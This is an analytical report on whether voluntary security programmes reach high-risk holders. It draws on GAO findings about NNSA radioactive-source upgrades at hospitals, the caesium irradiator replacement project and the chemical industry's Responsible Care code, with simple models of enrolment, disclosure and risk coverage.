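# Whether voluntary security and audit programmes reach the highest-risk holders of dangerous capabilities

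## What it means for a programme to reach a high-risk holder

In voluntary security and audit programmes, governments, industry associations or international bodies offer help, outside review or shared commitments to holders, meaning states, companies or sites that possess a dangerous material, technology or AI model. A programme is voluntary if the holder may decline it or leave it without legal penalty. Such programmes exist for radioactive sources in hospitals, chemical plants, states' nuclear material and, more recently, companies that train the most capable AI models. Much of their appeal is that they need no new law. But if the holders that decline are also the most likely to cause a disaster, a programme can enrol nearly every holder without reducing most of the danger.

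GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2012), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes one such refusal. In 2008 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, began offering hospitals free cameras, alarms and stronger doors for rooms containing highly radioactive sources. It wanted to prevent the theft of material for a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. One hospital in a major city had a machine for treating blood before transfusion, called a blood irradiator, that contained about 1,700 curies of radioactivity. In 1987, an abandoned machine with about 1,400 curies of caesium-137 killed four people in the Brazilian city of Goiânia and seriously contaminated 85 houses. Police in the hospital's city considered it high-risk, but the hospital declined the offer because its budget was already tight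 and it would have to pay for upkeep once the three-to-five-year warranty ran out. Its radiation safety officer thought the existing security adequate.

The hospital remained regulated after its refusal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2012), which licenses such machines, replied to GAO that the NNSA's upgrades come on top of binding security rules, that inspectors routinely check compliance and that violations can bring civil penalties. A voluntary programme therefore addresses the risk that remains under the compulsory rules. How much risk remains is open to dispute, since GAO's auditors saw an irradiator on a wheeled pallet near a loading dock at a hospital that had passed its latest inspection.

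### Three kinds of programme

The NNSA offers security assistance, meaning equipment, money, training or advice that helps a holder protect what it holds. This assistance changes something on the site itself, so it can lower risk even where management takes little interest in security, but only for as long as somebody maintains the equipment.

Peer reviews and audits change nothing by themselves. In a peer review, outside experts assess a holder at its own request and give non-binding advice. An audit is stricter because the outsider uses non-public information to check the holder's claims and practices against a standard. States can request peer reviews of their nuclear security, but few seem eager to. In its 2023 index of nuclear security conditions, the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) found that only Belarus and the United Kingdom had raised their scores for reassuring other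 states, both by hosting peer reviews. Eleven countries' scores had fallen since 2020.

Pledges and codes are the least demanding kind of programme. Members promise to follow certain practices, but no outsider has to check that they do unless the code adds an audit. The chemical industry's Responsible Care began as this kind of programme.

In practice, programmes mix these elements. The NNSA assesses a hospital before installing a security system and asks the hospital to sign a statement accepting responsibility for the system after the warranty ends. The statement is not legally binding, so the scheme is effectively assistance plus a pledge.

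### Who the highest-risk holders are

The highest-risk holder is the one whose expected harm is largest, counting the danger of what it holds, the weakness of its protection and the likelihood of misuse. These correspond to the standard terms of American security policy. DHS (2010), the lexicon of the US Department of Homeland Security, treats risk as a function of consequence, vulnerability and threat. Consequence is the effect of an event. For deliberate attacks, vulnerability is the likelihood that an attempt succeeds and threat is the likelihood that somebody makes one. FEMA's *Definition of Risk* gives the common shorthand:

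Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Suppose a successful theft from one site would do 1,000 units of harm, the chance of an attempt in a given year is 1 in 100, and an attempt would succeed half the time. The expected harm is 5 units a year. A second site has ten times as much to steal and the same chance of an attempt, but its guards would stop 99 attempts in 100. Its expected harm is 1 unit a year, so it is the smaller risk even though what it holds is far more dangerous.

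The risk ranking of American medical facilities can depend heavily on what is counted. According to GAO, the roughly 1,500 facilities with high-risk sources held about 28 million curies, based on the maximum their licences allowed. That total included 11 panoramic irradiators, large machines that can each contain up to 10 million curies of cobalt-60. A ranking by curies puts these machines far above a hospital with 1,700 curies. Yet the lapses that GAO's auditors saw were at ordinary hospitals and blood banks, including one where somebody had written the combination to the irradiator room on the door frame. GAO had left the panoramic machines for a later review, so it could not say whether they were better protected. Ranking by likelihood of misuse gives a third order, because a modest source in the middle of a large city may attract more interest than a bigger one elsewhere.

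The NNSA's ranking weighed the attractiveness of the material, the security of the site, the threat environment and the distance to a likely target. It also considered whether a facility had volunteered, which is sensible for an agency with a limited budget but means that the ranking reflected willingness as well as risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered only the amount of radioactivity, in curies, when it decided which hospitals had to meet its stricter controls.

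Weakness of protection is the hardest of the three to judge from outside. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) examined how DHS ranked chemical plants under a compulsory programme and found that the department treated every plant as equally vulnerable and ignored threat for about 90% of the plants it had ranked. The plants had answered detailed questions about their security, but officials did not use the answers because nobody had verified them and owners tended to overstate or understate their weaknesses. GAO (2013) later recorded its recommendation as implemented, so the finding no longer describes how DHS ranks plants. Other programmes face the same difficulty, because an agency can learn roughly what a site holds from a licence or purchase record, but someone usually has to visit to learn how well the site protects it. The problem is worse for a voluntary programme, which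 can inspect a site only with the holder's permission.

The same three-part division works for states. NTI (2014) scored countries with weapons-usable nuclear material separately on quantities and sites, security and control measures, and risk environment. It also scored them on international norms and domestic commitments. By the 2023 edition, risk environments had worsened in 12 of the 22 countries that still had such material, largely because of political instability and illicit activity. A state can therefore rise in the ranking without any change in its stockpile or security measures.

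The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a way to break risk into parts, but concluded that simply multiplying them is not an adequate way to estimate the risk of terrorism. The three influence one another. A thief who learns that a site is poorly guarded becomes more likely to try it, so in the example above the chance of an attempt would probably not be 1 in 100 at both sites. The product is therefore a poor basis for precise scores, though it is good enough to show why rankings diverge.

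### Four steps, and where each can fail

To reach a holder, a programme has to identify it, enrol it, examine the parts that carry the risk, and reduce that risk.

Identification fails when nobody knows that a site holds something dangerous, or when a faulty ranking classes a high-risk site as harmless. Even compulsory programmes have this problem. According to Chemical Facility Security News (2015), a specialist blog, GAO found in 2015 that DHS had no reasonable assurance that it had identified all of the highest-risk chemical facilities in the United States.

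The hospital with the blood irradiator is a failure of enrolment. The police knew about it and the NNSA was ready to pay, but the hospital refused. A facility can also be missing from a membership list because it is still waiting to be enlisted. NNSA officials told GAO that they limited their publicity because they did not want to enlist more facilities than they could fund in a reasonable time. The totals do not distinguish hospitals that are waiting from those that refused.

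Examination fails when a member opens the harmless parts of its operation and keeps the important ones closed. A state might invite reviewers to a power reactor but never show them its store of weapons-usable material, and still be a participant in good standing. Programmes often promise confidentiality in return for access, which can keep their findings from people with the power to act on them. The NNSA did not share its hospital assessments with the regulators' inspectors because it feared that hospitals would otherwise be less candid. As a result, the officials who learned most about a hospital's weaknesses could not order repairs.

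A programme fails to reduce risk when a holder joins, lets outsiders in, and then carries on as before. A reduction can also be lost over time. The NNSA could not require hospitals to keep the new equipment running after the warranty expired, and nine hospital and police officials in three states told GAO that this limited what the programme could achieve.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More generous funding may persuade a hospital worried about maintenance bills to take part, but it does not help a programme reach a site that nobody has found.

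### The share of risk covered

Programmes usually report how many holders have joined. The more informative quantity is the share of risk covered, the part of all holders' total risk that the programme actually examines:

Share of risk covered = Σ (rᵢ × eᵢ × xᵢ) ÷ Σ rᵢ

Here rᵢ is the risk that holder i carries, eᵢ is 1 if the holder has enrolled and 0 if not, and xᵢ is the share of its risk that the holder opens to examination. The sums run over all holders, enrolled or not. Dividing by the total follows the National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, which defines the relative risk of a biological agent as the probability that an attacker uses it times the expected consequences, divided by the sum of these products for all agents.

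Take 100 holders. Ninety carry 1 unit of risk each and ten carry 20 units each, which makes 290 units in all. Suppose that 85 of the low-risk holders enrol and only one of the high-risk holders does. The programme can announce that 86% of holders take part. It covers 85 + 20 = 105 units, or 36% of the risk. If the one high-risk member opens only half of its risk to examination, coverage falls to 95 units, or 33%. Other patterns of membership give very different results from the same 100 holders:

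| Who enrols | Share of holders | Share of risk covered |
|---|---|---|
| 85 low-risk, 1 high-risk, all fully open | 86% | 36% |
| The same, but the high-risk member opens half | 86% | 33% |
| All 100, but each high-risk member opens a tenth | 100% | 38% |
| Only the 10 high-risk holders, fully open | 10% | 69% |

Universal membership in the third row is worth hardly more than the lopsided membership in the first, and a programme with ten members beats both. If every holder carried the same risk and opened everything, the two percentages would always agree. When members open everything, the exact relation is

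Share of risk covered = share of holders enrolled + (covariance of risk and enrolment ÷ average risk)

The covariance is negative when high-risk holders enrol less often than the rest. In the first row it is about −1.44. Dividing that by the average risk of 2.9 gives about −0.50, so coverage is 0.86 − 0.50 = 0.36.

Unidentified holders make the programme's coverage look higher than it is. If two of the nine high-risk holders outside the programme are unidentified, an analyst will put total risk at 250 units instead of 290 and report coverage of 42% instead of the true 36%.

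Coverage is also only an upper limit on what a programme's examinations can achieve, because the formula stops at the third step. Suppose the members in the second row halve the risk in everything they open. That removes 47.5 units of risk, about 16% of the total, even though 86% of holders have joined. Some of that risk may return through what DHS calls "threat shifting", in which adversaries change their plans in response to a protective measure. In the DHS example, barriers around one government building in a row lead attackers to choose a neighbouring one. Better security at members could similarly raise the risk at holders that refused to join. DHS adds that shifting is not always easy for attackers, who may lose time, spend more or settle for a less damaging target, so the benefit may not all be lost.

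### What would count against the claim

The claim is that voluntary programmes tend to miss the highest-risk holders. This can mean that these holders are never identified, that they enrol less often than others, or that they enrol but open less to inspection or improve less. One hospital's refusal does not establish the claim, because the claim is about a tendency.

The claim that voluntary programmes fail to reach high-risk holders would be weakened if those holders enrolled at least as often as others and then improved. Enrolment alone would not be enough, because a poor performer may join for the sake of appearances. Evidence of improvement also has to account for self-selection. Holders decide for themselves whether to join, so members with better security than non-members may have had it before they joined.

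The other is that the holders outside a programme pose little risk. This could be true even if high-risk holders refuse more often than the rest, provided something else already keeps their risk low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission in effect argued this in its reply to GAO, saying that a hospital without the free upgrades still meets an adequate standard. GAO disagreed, based on visits to 26 facilities, a sample it did not claim was representative. Disputes like this are hard to settle because non-members have very often refused entry to the people who could measure their risk.

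## Why high-risk holders may refuse help, and what hospitals did when it was offered

A holder can have sound reasons to turn down free help. A hospital that joins a voluntary programme, for example, can tell its trustees and the local police that federal experts have checked its security, and it may receive equipment that it would otherwise have to buy. In return, it has to fix the weaknesses the experts find, paying for whatever the programme doesn't cover, and reveal them to outsiders who might tell a regulator, an insurer or a newspaper. The benefits are often much the same for every member, but the burdens of repair and disclosure grow with the number of weaknesses, so the holders with the most to fix have the most reason to stay out.

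### A model of the decision

Suppose joining is worth 10 to every holder, less 2 for fixing each weakness and 1 for its exposure. A holder with n weaknesses then gains a net 10 − 3n. This is 1 with three weaknesses and −2 with four, so every holder with more than three refuses.

Now suppose the programme pays 2 per weakness, which covers the repairs. Only the cost of exposure remains, the gain becomes 10 − n, and the limit moves from three weaknesses to ten, where a holder just breaks even. In general, a holder joins if

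n ≤ benefit of joining ÷ (repair cost + exposure cost − subsidy)

with the costs and the subsidy counted per weakness.

The form of the subsidy matters as well as its size. A flat grant of 6 gives a holder with three weaknesses as much as the repair subsidy would, but it raises the limit only to five, because a holder with twenty weaknesses gets no more than a holder with one. Confidentiality can also raise the limit to five, without any subsidy, if the programme keeps its findings so secret that exposure does the holder no harm. If the programme also pays for all the repairs, there is no limit. The NNSA's offer to hospitals came close to this, since the agency paid for the equipment and kept its assessments from the regulators' inspectors, but it left the upkeep to the hospital.

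The benefit of 10 may be too high for security, because if thieves turned a hospital's caesium into a dirty bomb, most of the damage would fall on the surrounding city. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) adds that insurance against such attacks is limited, so the federal government might have to pay much of the cost. A hospital that weighs only its own costs and benefits can therefore refuse an upgrade that would be well worth having for the city.

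The model also assumes that a holder knows how weak its security is, and many hospitals probably did not. At the 26 medical facilities that GAO visited for its 2012 report, 15 officials said they had backgrounds in radiation safety or facilities management and little experience of security. One man responsible for a blood bank's irradiator had previously worked in construction. A manager who underestimates the weaknesses will expect few repairs, and so a low cost of joining, but will also see little point in the help.

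### When the weakest holders join first

A programme can also attract the badly run holders and not the well-run ones. Suppose that membership costs a fee of 5 and protects members from lawsuits, and that this protection is worth 4 per weakness because lawsuits are a greater risk for a badly run site. If repairs and exposure still cost 3 per weakness, a holder with n weaknesses gains 4n − 3n − 5, or n − 5, from joining. Holders with fewer than 5 weaknesses therefore stay out, and those with more than 5 join.

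| Weaknesses | Gain with no subsidy | Gain if the programme pays for repairs | Gain if membership protects against lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 9 | −4 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | −2 |
| 4 | −2 | 6 | −1 |
| 10 | −20 | 0 | 5 |
| 20 | −50 | −10 | 15 |

The direction of the effect depends on whether an extra weakness adds more to the benefit of joining than to the burden. It reverses most easily in a lax programme. A member that fixes nothing and shows nothing avoids both the 2 and the 1, so protection worth as little as 1 per weakness produces the same n − 5 as before. Poor performers should therefore tend to avoid demanding programmes and join lax ones. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found the second pattern in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which more polluting companies were more likely to join.

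### Why silence may give a refuser away

The model assumes that refusing help carries no penalty, but there is a strong economic argument against that assumption. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) study sellers who know the quality of their goods and buyers who do not. Both show that if sellers can prove their claims at no cost and buyers treat silence as a bad sign, then in equilibrium every seller reveals its quality except perhaps the worst, whose quality buyers can infer from its silence.

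The argument works by unravelling. Suppose six holders have 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 weaknesses, and an insurer charges each of them 1 for every weakness it believes they have. If nobody discloses, the insurer charges everyone the average, 2.5. The holders with 0, 1 and 2 weaknesses are overpaying, so they disclose. The insurer now knows that the others have 3, 4 or 5 and raises their charge to 4, so the holder with 3 discloses too. The charge for the remaining two rises to 4.5, the holder with 4 discloses, and the insurer can work out that the last one has 5.

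If this held for security programmes, a hospital could not protect itself by refusing a free assessment. Refusing would show everyone that it had something to hide, and knowing this should lead it to accept. The programme could then find the weakest sites without a subsidy, although it might still need one to get them repaired.

A modest cost of disclosure is enough to stop the process. Suppose a holder must spend 1.2 to prove its record to the insurer, perhaps on auditors' fees and staff time. The holders with 0 and 1 weaknesses still gain by disclosing when the charge is 2.5. The average among the rest is then 3.5, so the holder with 2 also gains by disclosing, since it pays 2 plus 1.2. But the holder with 3 would then pay 4.2 to disclose and 4 to stay silent. It stays silent, as do the two with more weaknesses, so the insurer never sees the records of the worst half of the group. In security,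 disclosure can do much more harm than a fee would, because a list of a site's weaknesses is also useful to a thief. A holder can limit that danger by disclosing only to trusted officials, but then the public cannot react to the weaknesses.

The audience also has to know that the holder had something to disclose and chose not to. This condition can fail badly, as GAO's 2012 figures show. The NNSA had identified 1,503 medical facilities with high-risk sources and finished its upgrades at 321, which left 1,182 without them. Only 14 of these had refused. An outsider who guessed that a hospital without the upgrades had turned them down would have been right about 1% of the time, because nearly all the others were still waiting, negotiating or unaware of the offer. GAO described one hospital's refusal without naming the hospital, so a reader in the same city could not have held the decision against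 it.

Finally, a holder loses nothing by keeping quiet unless somebody penalises silence, even if everyone draws the right conclusion from it. The insurer in the example raises its charge, but patients are unlikely to choose a hospital by the lock on its irradiator room, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered a hospital adequately secure as long as it met the binding rules. A credible background threat of a penalty could make refusal less attractive. In the joining model, a penalty of 20 for refusing would raise the limit from three weaknesses to ten, as the repair subsidy did.

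The unravelling argument is therefore best read as a list of conditions a programme would have to meet before it could rely on reputation. It would have to publish whom it had asked and who had declined, keep disclosure easy and safe, and have an audience with some power over the holder. The hospital programme did not meet most of these conditions. It was designed to win the hospitals' trust, and naming those that refused would have been hard to reconcile with that aim.

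### Whether membership changes the members

Self-selection also makes it hard to measure a programme's effect on the holders who do join. Scholars of international law have argued over the same problem for decades. States mostly comply with the treaties they sign, but they also choose which treaties to sign. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, suspected that much of the good record was due to shallow treaties, which require little more than states would have done anyway. On this view, a high rate of compliance may mean that an agreement requires too little.

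The sharpest disagreement was over Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, under which governments promise not to restrict payments for current transactions such as imports. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that governments that made this promise were less likely to impose such restrictions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether the promise had restrained them or whether they had been unlikely to impose restrictions anyway. She used a statistical model that tried to account for unrecorded differences between governments, such as their willingness to keep markets open, and found that the legal commitment itself then had little effect.

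Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They accepted that selection was a real problem but pointed out that a treaty can attract willing states and still change how they behave. They also objected to von Stein's method because it relied on strong assumptions about how the unrecorded differences were distributed. When they compared signatories with non-signatories that had similar recorded characteristics, most of the treaty's effect remained.

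The dispute is mainly about how to handle differences between governments that nobody has measured. Von Stein's method accounts for them, but only if its assumptions are right. Matching needs fewer such assumptions, but it cannot rule out that two similar-looking governments had different intentions. Both results concern a single treaty obligation, so neither carries over directly to hospitals or chemical plants.

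Self-selection is less of a problem for security assistance than for a pledge. If NNSA contractors bolt an alarm to an irradiator, the programme is almost certainly responsible for it, although a well-run hospital might eventually have bought one itself. Officials at 11 of the 16 facilities GAO visited that had received or were about to receive upgrades said the programme had made them more secure, but those officials had all chosen to take part. A fairer test would compare hospitals that already had upgrades with hospitals that had volunteered and were still waiting, because both groups were willing. This comparison would still need care because the NNSA did not choose the order at random.

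### The hospitals that said no

The hospital programme is a good test of the joining model because the subsidy was so large. By early 2012 the NNSA had spent about $105 million on the 321 finished facilities. It paid the full cost of each upgrade, which averaged $317,800. During the three- to five-year warranty, it also spent an average of $40,000 a year per facility on maintenance, labour and visits to check that the hospital was operating the system properly. After that, the hospital took over the costs, estimated at $10,000 a year.

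By July 2012, 14 facilities had declined the NNSA's help. NNSA officials told GAO that management at nine did not want any help. Three would not accept the full set of upgrades. The other two either faced bankruptcy or planned to have their radioactive sources removed. Four of the 14 were in large urban areas that the NNSA considered high-risk, and together the 14 held more than 41,000 curies.

These reasons only partly support the model. The hospital with the 1,700-curie blood irradiator fits it well, because it objected to upkeep, the one cost the subsidy did not cover in the long run. Upkeep of $10,000 a year could outweigh equipment worth some thirty times as much because the cost would have recurred and the equipment mainly protected other people. The three hospitals that rejected the full package may also have been weighing cost or disruption. GAO did not record why the nine that wanted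 no help at all refused it. They may have feared exposure, disliked having federal contractors on site or thought their security good enough.

A holder that refuses help may later accept it, as one blood bank did. It had an irradiator of about 1,400 curies, and its senior managers wanted to wait until the bank moved to a new building, which they expected within three years. GAO's auditors visited, saw that a thief could get at the machine, and discussed this with the staff, who agreed. In February 2012 the auditors contacted the NNSA. The blood bank then volunteered, and the agency drew up a plan to secure the irradiator by October. Neither the subsidy nor the law had changed. The bank seems to have changed its mind because somebody from outside pointed out the weakness and followed it up, though the interest of Congress's auditors may have carried more weight than a letter from the NNSA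 would have.

### How much the refusers held

The 14 facilities that refused do not appear to have been the most dangerous, at least by average radioactivity. They were 0.9% of the 1,503 facilities and held about 0.15% of the roughly 28 million curies. On these figures, the average refuser held about a sixth as much radioactivity as the average facility.

The comparison is misleading because the 11 panoramic irradiators, which are industrial-scale machines, dominate the total. They were in seven states, which can be excluded using GAO's table of facilities and curies by state. The remaining states and territories had 1,127 facilities with about 2.2 million curies, an average of about 1,960 per facility. The 14 refusers averaged more than 2,900, about 50% more than ordinary medical facilities.

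Neither version deserves much weight. With only 14 sites, one or two large machines could raise the average. The two refusers that GAO visited had about 1,700 and 1,400 curies, both below the 1,960 of a typical site, so the other 12 must have averaged over 3,100. The national total is based on licensed maximums, so it ignores decay. Cobalt-60 loses half its radioactivity in a little over five years and caesium-137 in about 30, so the licensed figure overstates the radioactivity of old cobalt machines more than that of old caesium ones.

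A source's activity in curies is a poor guide to the harm it could do, because physical form can matter more than quantity. Blood irradiators traditionally contain caesium chloride, a crystalline powder. According to Physics Today's *Replacing high risk radioactive materials remains a challenge*, it dissolves so readily in water that it is easy to disperse and can diffuse through concrete. Cobalt sources are usually solid metal, which is much harder to spread over a city.

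An accident in Seattle showed how much damage a small amount of caesium can do. In May 2019 an NNSA subcontractor breached the source in an irradiator at the University of Washington's Harborview Medical Center. About 1.25 curies escaped, less than a thousandth of what a typical blood irradiator holds. Ventilation systems and a lift shaft spread the contamination through the building, which the university kept closed until April 2021. More than 200 researchers and laboratory staff had to move. GAO reported in 2024 that the NNSA put the total cost at $156 million. A source of 1.25 curies would be too small to fall under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's enhanced security rules.

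Larger releases do not seem to cause proportionally more damage. The international scale for radioactive sources runs from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5. A category 1 source has at least 100 times the activity of a category 3 source of the same material. In studies from 2017 and 2018 that GAO cites, Sandia National Laboratories estimated that a dirty bomb would cause between $24 billion and $30 billion in economic damage whether it contained a category 1 or a category 3 quantity. Most of the damage would come from evacuation, clean-up and lost business, which depend heavily on where the bomb goes off. If those estimates are even roughly right, the number of sites, weighted by location, is a better guide to the potential damage than the number of curies. By that measure, the most important detail about the 14 is that four were in large cities. This would be easier to interpret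 with a figure for how many of all 1,503 facilities were in such places.

Curies also don't measure vulnerability or threat. GAO judged the blood bank vulnerable and the police considered the hospital high-risk, but there is no comparable assessment of the other 12 refusers.

### Why the refusal rate is unknown

The NNSA had not offered upgrades to all 1,503 facilities, so the 14 refusals do not show that refusal was rare. The agency limited its publicity and looked for places where it could upgrade several sites close together. It also relied on state regulators to find volunteers, and some regulators were keener than others. Michigan, with 36 facilities, and Wisconsin, with 27, had received no upgrades. Hawaii, with five facilities, and Rhode Island, with nine, had each received more than $1 million.

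Even so, the rate of recorded refusals lies between 0.9% and 4.2%. At least 321 facilities had accepted and 14 had refused, so the NNSA had received answers from at least 335. The rate was 4.2% if it had asked only those 335, and 0.9% if it had asked every facility on its list. The true figure is probably below 4.2%, because other hospitals had agreed and were still waiting for their equipment.

Even the upper bound is low, which counts against the idea that high-risk holders generally refuse help. However, volunteers came forward first, so the hospitals the NNSA had not yet approached may have been less willing. Hospitals that never answered a letter or kept postponing a meeting may also be missing from the 14. With those caveats, refusal explains very little of the gap between 321 and 1,503. The programme had not reached most of the remaining facilities because it had too little money and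 did too little outreach. The NNSA expected the work to take until 2025 and cost $608 million in total.

GAO recommended that the NNSA promote the programme more actively, especially to facilities in or near cities. GAO reported in 2024 that the agency had since written to and telephoned state regulators and licence holders to find more volunteers. The agency's programmes were still voluntary, and GAO now described the upgrades as partially subsidised, although in 2012 the NNSA had paid all the initial costs. The binding rules had changed little since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission combined its security orders into a single regulation in 2013. The commission still based its requirements on the deaths and injuries that radiation could cause within a short time and left out economic damage, so it saw less need than the NNSA did for measures beyond the existing rules.

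### Replacing the caesium

Since 2014 the NNSA has also helped hospitals give up their caesium through its Cesium Irradiator Replacement Project. American Nuclear Society's *Last of Cs-137 irradiators removed from South Carolina* (2026) explains that the project offers facilities incentives to exchange their caesium machines for safer devices such as X-ray irradiators, which contain no radioactive source. In the defence authorisation act for the 2019 fiscal year, Congress set the goal of eliminating caesium blood irradiators from the United States by the end of 2027 and authorised the NNSA to subsidise the exchange. The deadline is a target for the agency, and hospitals can legally keep their machines.

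Without the subsidy, a hospital has little reason to part with a working irradiator, or even a disused one. GAO's *High-Risk Radioactive Material* (2023) found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not require licence holders to dispose of a source they no longer use unless they are ending all licensed activity at the location. Commercial sites generally cannot accept the waste from large caesium sources. A broker told GAO that disposing of a category 2 quantity of caesium might cost $200,000 to $220,000. That is comparable to the price of a new caesium irradiator, which the National Academies' *Radioactive Sources* (2021) put at $200,000 to $350,000. The National Academies concluded that disposal costs might deter owners from switching to alternatives.

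The project covers most of that cost. *Office of Radiological Security* (Hirsch, 2025), a presentation by the head of the NNSA office in charge, lists free removal and disposal, which she valued at $500,000 per device, and repayment of half the price of the new X-ray machine. The money seems to have been decisive for some owners. One official at a medical facility told GAO that without it the facility would have kept all its caesium sources and accepted the risk and the extra security work. A licence holder elsewhere said that without the money their institution would probably still have a caesium irradiator.

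Replacement addresses the objection that kept the hospital with the 1,700-curie irradiator out of the upgrade programme. Owners have to pay for the upkeep of cameras and alarms, but a hospital that gives up its caesium no longer has to guard it. In the joining model, the benefit of taking part now rises with the number of weaknesses, because a badly protected hospital avoids more future security spending than a well-protected one. This applies only to hospitals that expected to spend the money. A hospital that thought its old lock was good enough would save nothing on security, although it would still get a new machine at half price.

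The results are much better than those of the upgrade programme in 2012. By July 2025, according to Hirsch, the NNSA had removed 373 blood irradiators, and 91% of the national stock was gone or under contract for removal. NNSA's *Making America safer* (2026) put the figure at 94% in February 2026 and said the agency was on track to finish by the end of 2027. In July NNSA (2026) declared North Dakota the 14th state or territory without high-risk quantities of caesium-137.

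These are the NNSA's own figures, and "under contract" includes machines that are still in place. The share rose by three percentage points in about seven months. At that pace, the agency would have contracts for the remaining 6% by about April 2027, leaving about eight months to remove the last machines. The agency says planning a removal takes months to years. The target is therefore attainable but tight, and meeting it depends on the last owners being as willing to sign as earlier ones.

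The 94% figure is also a share of machines, not of risk, so an irradiator in a guarded laboratory counts as much as one beside an unalarmed window. If each machine in the remaining 6% carried five times the risk of each of the others, the holdouts would account for about 24% of the original risk, and the project would have covered 76%. That is still most of the risk, even though the example assumes a steep concentration among the holdouts. The caesium project is thus fairly strong evidence that a voluntary programme can reach nearly all the holders of a dangerous material when it pays for most of what they would otherwise lose.

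It helped that the NNSA knew where the machines were, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tracks sources of this size. It also helped that owners had an alternative. According to the trade news site HSToday, GAO examined six uses of high-risk radioactive materials in 2021 and found that X-ray machines were a technically viable replacement for caesium blood irradiators, but that substitutes for the americium-241 in oil and gas well-logging equipment were still under development.

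Progress has been slower with the caesium irradiators that researchers use on cells and laboratory animals. Hirsch's figure for these was 61% in July 2025, against 91% for blood irradiators, although the removal offer covers both. The 2027 goal excludes research machines, which may explain part of the difference. The subsidy may also encourage some owners to wait. GAO warned in 2023 that holders of large caesium sources, who had no duty to dispose of them and little prospect of doing so cheaply, might store them indefinitely or until the NNSA collected them.

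## Poor performers that join and do not improve: the chemical industry's Responsible Care

A holder that joins a programme and carries on as before is harder for an agency to spot than a hospital that refuses free security equipment, because the holder counts as a success in the enrolment figures. The best-documented case is Responsible Care, a code of practice for American chemical companies. Federal law requires chemical plants above a certain size to report their toxic emissions every year, whether or not their owners have joined, so economists can compare members with non-members.

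Responsible Care was a response to the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak killed thousands of people. King and Lenox cite polls in which favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most of the public did not distinguish one company from another, so careful companies shared the blame for careless ones. In October 1989 the main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (later renamed the American Chemistry Council), adopted the code to improve its members' conduct and reputation.

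### What members promised

Responsible Care began with ten principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities and left the results to each company. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but they chose by how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year a company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could in principle revoke a company's membership, but it had expelled nobody when King and Lenox wrote.

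The code was less voluntary than it sounds, because every member of the association had to adopt it. A company that wanted the association's lobbying had to accept Responsible Care as well, so in terms of the joining model, the association had tied the code to a benefit that was worth having anyway. Most members already belonged when the code arrived and had never weighed it up by itself. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data for 1988 to 2001 (*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*), 89% of the records for members' plants come from companies that had been in the association in 1988 and 1989.

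Oversight became stricter during the 1990s. At first, only an outside consultant knew how individual members were doing, according to Nash in *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002). In 1996 the association began giving the names of laggards to a committee of its board, which urged them to do more, and some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure. Members could also ask for a review by managers from other chemical companies and people from outside the industry, and about half had done so by July 2000. The reviewers checked that a company had, for example, a plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company decided who could read their report.

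### Who belonged

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the size of accidental spill that triggers emergency action under federal law. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. Because large plants emit more than small ones and some products are dirtier to make, they estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit in each sector and year. They then scored every plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

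In their model of membership in 1990, more polluting companies were more likely to belong, with a coefficient of 0.237 on this score and a standard error of 0.069. About 8.6% of the companies belonged that year. For a company with that chance of membership, a score one standard deviation worse raises the chance to about 12%. The sector mattered more, as a similar shift towards dirtier lines of business raises the chance to about 20%.

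This pattern is consistent with adverse selection, but it does not prove that poor performers joined to hide. Large, well-known companies also joined more often, and they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. King and Lenox did not find that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990. Companies that entered between 1991 and 1996 were dirtier than those that stayed outside, but so were companies that left. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look worse than they were.

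The heaviest polluters joined Responsible Care. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data, members owned 37% of the plants, and their average plant released about seven times as much toxicity-weighted air pollution as a non-member's. On those rounded figures, members produced around 80% of the pollution. This pattern of enrolment would be ideal if outsiders examined the members, but in the programme's early years they did not, so the share of risk covered was close to zero.

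### Whether membership sped improvement

King and Lenox found no evidence that Responsible Care sped up its members' improvement. In their main model, members' scores improved more slowly than non-members' by 0.045 a year, a statistically significant but modest difference of about a ninth of the standard deviation of yearly changes. They then compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. The estimate was −0.070, but so few companies had changed status that it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had failed to speed up improvement than that it had slowed it down.

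The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the period. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have improved non-members' performance more than members', perhaps because campaigners turned their attention to companies outside it.

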